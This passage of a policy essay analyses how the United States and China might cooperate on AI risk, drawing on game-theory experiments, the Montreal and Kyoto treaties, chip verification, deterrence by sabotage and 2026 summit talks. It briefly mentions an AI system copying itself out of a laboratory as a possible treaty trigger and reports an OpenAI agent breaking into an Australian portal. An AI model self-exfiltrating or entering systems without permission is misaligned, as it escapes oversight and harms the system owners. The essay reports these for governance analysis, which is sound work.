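The payoffs explain the sudden drop. If the danger point could be anywhere from 140 to 160, one more chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth about €0.75 to the player who contributes the chip, and every chip also pays €0.05, for a total of about €0.80. An expensive chip costs €1, so each player would rather leave it to someone else, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is only 145 to 155, the same chip cuts the chance by about 10 points and is worth about €1.55, which is more than it costs. Fear of the disaster is then enough to make players contribute, if they expect the others to contribute too.

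AI is much closer to the bottom row of the table. Nobody knows at what point a system would become too dangerous to control, and experts disagree about whether such a point exists. There is also no agreed scale for measuring it. Governments can measure the computing power used to train a model, but as methods improve, the same amount of computing power produces more capable models.

Cooperation is easier with only two main players. In the bottom row, an extra chip was worth about €2 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the person who paid for it. If two players had shared the same €2, each would have got €1, just enough to cover the chip's cost. The United States and China each bear enough of the danger that uncertainty should hurt their cooperation less than it hurt the students'.

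Better information about the danger may come as AI advances. Hurlstone and colleagues tested a warning halfway through a ten-round game, with 240 people playing in groups of six. At first, players knew only that the danger point lay between $0 and $240 in total contributions. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–$132 improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one that narrowed it only to $84–$156 did not. An alarming AI incident would resemble the less precise warning if experts still disagreed about how close the danger was.

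These were students playing for small sums, whereas governments have advisers, voters and years to negotiate, but the theory gives the same result. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) finds that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be leaves cooperation unchanged, while uncertainty about what would trigger it normally makes coordination collapse. Tests that show which abilities make a model dangerous may therefore help an agreement more than further warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be. But the tests could also show that the danger is far off, which would give both countries a reason to race for longer.

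### What Montreal had and Kyoto lacked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew without penalty in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit.

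Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compared what the two treaties were expected to do for the United States. The estimates in the last two rows are his:

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to make cuts | All members, with extra time for poorer ones | Industrialised countries only |
| Trade with countries outside the treaty | Ban on the controlled chemicals | No restriction |
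| Payments | A fund covers poorer countries' extra costs | Rich countries can buy credits for cuts made elsewhere |
| Expected benefit to the United States | About $3.6 trillion | About $12 billion |
| Expected cost to the United States | $21 billion | About $325 billion |

National benefit explains much of why the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein reports that the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Under Kyoto, Americans would have paid most of the cost of a benefit that went largely to other countries.

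The trade ban then brought in countries with less to gain, because once most of the world had joined, a country outside the treaty lost access to most suppliers and customers for the chemicals. Staying out cost more than complying, and the fund made complying cheap. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its limit faced a stricter one in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that tightening Kyoto's limits would have achieved nothing without a way to enforce both participation and compliance. He also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

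Securing dangerous models is the part of AI safety most like the Montreal Protocol on ozone, because a leading country gives up little compared with what it protects at home. Slowing frontier AI development is more like the Kyoto Protocol on climate, at least for a government that values its lead highly and doubts the danger. Such a government would expect to lose more than it gained.

The few countries that make the most advanced chips, and the machines that produce them, could also use trade as leverage by selling only to buyers whose data centres accept inspection. But the Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because a country could escape it by complying. No Chinese safety commitment would lift the American chip controls, so the controls give China no reason to test its models.

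Barrett prefers to break the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases. The same approach to AI would mean separate, linked agreements on incident reporting, model security, military use and the speed of frontier development. The two governments could then make progress on the first three while still deadlocked over the fourth.

### Checking chips and training

An agreement to slow down is worth little to a country that can't tell whether its rival has slowed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) examines how states that distrust each other could check compliance without revealing secrets about their models. Much of the work concerns chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

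In one method, inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre, and the operator keeps a sealed record of what the chips do, which nobody can alter later. Inspectors then pick parts of the record at random and rerun the calculations on equipment that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They don't need to see most of the work, because if a cheat hides a forbidden training run in 300 parts of the record, checking 1 percent of all parts gives inspectors about a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the 300.

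The method covers only chips that a country has declared. A hidden data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need roughly 14 megawatts, which is easy to conceal among factories. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to trace them from the few plants that make them, and China's growing production would make that harder. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a country needs to cheat. Some of the verification equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that the United States and China would both trust, so a government that wants it ready for a crisis has to fund it years earlier.

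Verification doesn't have to be perfect. In a stag hunt, a good chance of catching a large violation early may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty must also follow when inspectors find a violation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. This threat would deter countries from trying. The paper calls the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that something like it already exists because AI projects are so vulnerable to sabotage.

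Deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it has the great advantage of requiring no trust or signed agreement. But the threat is less effective when the project promises a larger gain. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The threat deters it only if sabotage has more than an 80 percent chance of working. If success is worth 400, that chance must be above 95 percent.

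The rivals would also need to know when to strike. Unlike a missile launch, a dangerous step in AI research might look like any other training run. Because the danger point is unknown, a government could strike a harmless project and start a war. Sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it, so the attacker would have to repeat it against a target that was better protected each time. In Root's models of the American-Chinese rivalry, sabotage and the option of striking first can make matters worse.

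Deterrence might still help a treaty. A country that could damage its rival's project would have a way to respond if inspectors found a violation, and both countries would have a reason to let inspectors in if secrecy made an attack more likely.

### Treaties that wait for others

A country can sign a treaty that binds it only if its rival also signs. This removes the risk in the earlier stag hunt, where a country that tested alone ended up 10 behind. If the rival signs and complies, the country gets 5. If the rival never signs, the country gets 0 and is no worse off than before.

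If a treaty takes effect only after certain named countries ratify it, each of those countries has a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force. An AI treaty with such a condition should name as few countries as possible.

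Governments could also agree to restrain AI development only if evidence of danger appears. For example, they might agree now to stop training larger models if an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory and kept running. This promise is easier to make because a government that thinks the danger is remote expects never to have to keep it. But the company or country where the incident happened would hold the evidence, as OpenAI did after its agent breached the Australian portal. The agreement would therefore need inspectors or whistleblowers, so that it didn't depend only on that company or country reporting itself.

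### Sharing the gains in return for safety

A country that expects to lose a race may accept limits in return for a promised share of the winner's gains. In the RAND example from the last section, neither country would gain by abandoning mutual care if the winner gave the loser a little more than 13 of its 100.

The best-known proposal, the *windfall clause*, is for companies rather than states. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits it later makes. In the paper's example, the company would give away 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year would give away about $250 billion, or about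 $30 per person worldwide. A company that earned less than $120 billion would give nothing, so the promise costs little today.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models whether companies would sign such a clause. In the model, they benefit from joining in many situations, join more often when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The clause is harder to apply to a race between the United States and China because states, unlike companies, can't sign contracts that a court will enforce.

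#### What a leader could offer

States could trade three things for safety commitments: access to models, chips and revenue.

The leader would give up the least by offering access to its models. According to the earlier account of national gains, the leader is better off selling to everyone, which makes a promise to keep selling believable and a threat to stop less believable. A follower that was cut off would also lose less because it could use open-weight models instead. Access would matter more to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia than to China, which has good models of its own.

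China cares more about chips. But at the end of his November trip to Asia, Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US chips are also becoming less useful in bargaining. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China is building its own supply. Bessent thinks China is still many years behind. If he is right, the US can keep bargaining with chips for some time, though with less effect each year.

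The most direct way to share the gains would be to share revenue. In the national account, if the companies paid a tenth of all profits to other countries, the American gain from leading would fall from 8 to 7.2. The richest tenth of households, who own most of the shares, would bear most of that loss, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. A typical household could therefore gain from an agreement that the richest households would oppose.

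#### Who would pay, and who would believe it

The cost could fall on AI companies' shareholders, through a levy on profits, or on taxpayers. A levy is fairer, since the companies create the risk, but they could move profits abroad unless other countries charged it too. Congress would have to approve taxpayers' money every year, and few members would vote to pay China. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead with China.

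Getting a country to believe it will be paid for holding back is the harder problem. A country that had just won the AI race would no longer need the loser's restraint, so it would have no reason to pay for it. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia broke those assurances 20 years later. The June order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 makes American promises of access harder to believe.

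Payment in instalments would help. If the leader owes 13 and pays 1 at each successful inspection, neither side can lose more than one instalment by trusting the other. A foreign public fund could also own shares in AI companies in advance, so that its gains wouldn't depend on a later decision to pay. Neither method would bind a winner powerful enough to ignore its obligations, so gain-sharing offers little to a government that mainly fears domination.

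### Clubs and bystanders

If a treaty for everyone would be shallow, a few countries can start with a deeper one. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note the growing interest in small groups that reach agreements before the large conferences. Their example is the joint American and Chinese announcement on emissions, which many people saw as an attempt to spur less willing countries. William Nordhaus (2015) proposed in *Climate Clubs* that members charge a tariff on imports from non-members, and his model suggests that even a low tariff could hold a large club together.

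An AI club could consist of the United States and the allies that supply its chips. Its members could quickly agree on testing and security and deny chips to countries that refused. But the club would leave out China, the country whose restraint matters most to Americans, and might confirm Beijing's belief that safety is a pretext for containment. A club of the United States and China would include both frontier developers but leave out nearly everyone who would suffer from their mistakes.

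Countries that build no frontier AI are like the outsiders in Barrett's theory. They benefit from others' restraint without giving anything up, but they can't do much to bring it about. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have more leverage because they supply things that no frontier developer can do without. Others can require developers to follow safety rules in return for access to their markets or to sites for data centres. Small countries could do this together, since a developer can ignore one of them more easily than thirty.

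The most immediate interest of countries outside a US-China AI agreement is in hearing about accidents. A hotline between the United States and China gives Australia no right to be told of an incident, even when an American AI agent has broken into an Australian system. Outside countries could ask to be told of any incident that affects them, in return for supporting whatever the two powers agree. Some would also want money or access to AI, much as poorer countries sought money and technology under the Montreal Protocol.

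### The United States and China since 2023

The record between the two main powers is short, and the written part of it is shorter.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, California, and authorised talks between officials, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

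In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement still allows AI in nuclear command systems, where it could analyse warnings and advise the people who decide. It included no inspections, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted to do, which probably explains why this was the first point they could settle.

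The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks, Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, the first since Trump returned to office (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

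#### September

The first round took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports. (Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

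The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and appoint technical staff. One trigger might be an AI agent entering the other country's computer systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The breach of the Australian portal would not have met that threshold even if the portal had been Chinese. Since OpenAI and Anthropic still decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, the American government might have nothing to pass on.

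Bessent has suggested a wider agenda, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before the next summit.

#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the American government tightened its chip controls and two days after China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. That goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted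 the countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

"Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or only takes two seconds to approve a machine's plan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Even with clear limits, neither country could check the other's compliance from outside.

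The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, KJZZ reports. The announcement was still a notable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. Two months after the September summit, the scope of the incident channel was also unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

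| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Has agreed to | Human control of nuclear decisions; a dialogue; an incident channel in principle | The same |
| Has announced | Human involvement in major military decisions; joint guardrails | Closer cooperation on AI; AI under human control |
| Resists | International regulation; any easing of controls on the best chips | Limits that would keep it behind; the chip controls |

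Neither government has offered to slow frontier development, accept inspections or share gains. The steps they have agreed to require little sacrifice and do not reduce the American lead, which is what Barrett's theory and Fearon's would both predict for a first agreement. Chris McGuire, the former American official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University still sees a modest use for the talks, because each side can explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

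#### China's position

China publicly supports joint rules more than the United States does. Its foreign ministry calls the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China also requires companies to register chatbots and assess their security before offering them to the public, though these rules focus more on content than on loss of control.

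Beijing has a reasonable case against American proposals. American companies are racing to build AGI, while the Los Angeles Times describes Chinese policy as focused more on using AI in factories and services. From Beijing's point of view, the United States creates most of the danger and asks China to help contain it while denying China chips. China also courts other countries with open-source models, as Roytburg reports, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

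American sceptics answer that restraint benefits whichever country is behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI and thinks it lags because it lacks computing power. Some in Washington now think that earlier agreements on trade and cybersecurity favoured China. A UN body where most members build no frontier AI would also put more pressure on the United States than on any other country.

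China's actions so far fit both a sincere fear of AI and a wish only to catch up, since either motive would lead a country that is behind to call for safeguards and oppose chip controls. Only a country with the first motive would accept terms that preserved the gap. If China accepted inspections of its own data centres and a proportional slowdown, it would be hard to call its concern tactical. The United States could test this by proposing such terms, but it has not offered to accept the same limits itself.

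#### Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July the United States was already cutting the agenda and treating the summit as a backdrop for that meeting (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026). That leaves little room for the other members to press their own concerns about AI.

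The guardrails will also compete with trade for the two governments' attention. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before then. A summit that produced only a written definition of a reportable incident and a named office on each side to receive reports would have achieved little, but that would still be more than either government has published so far.
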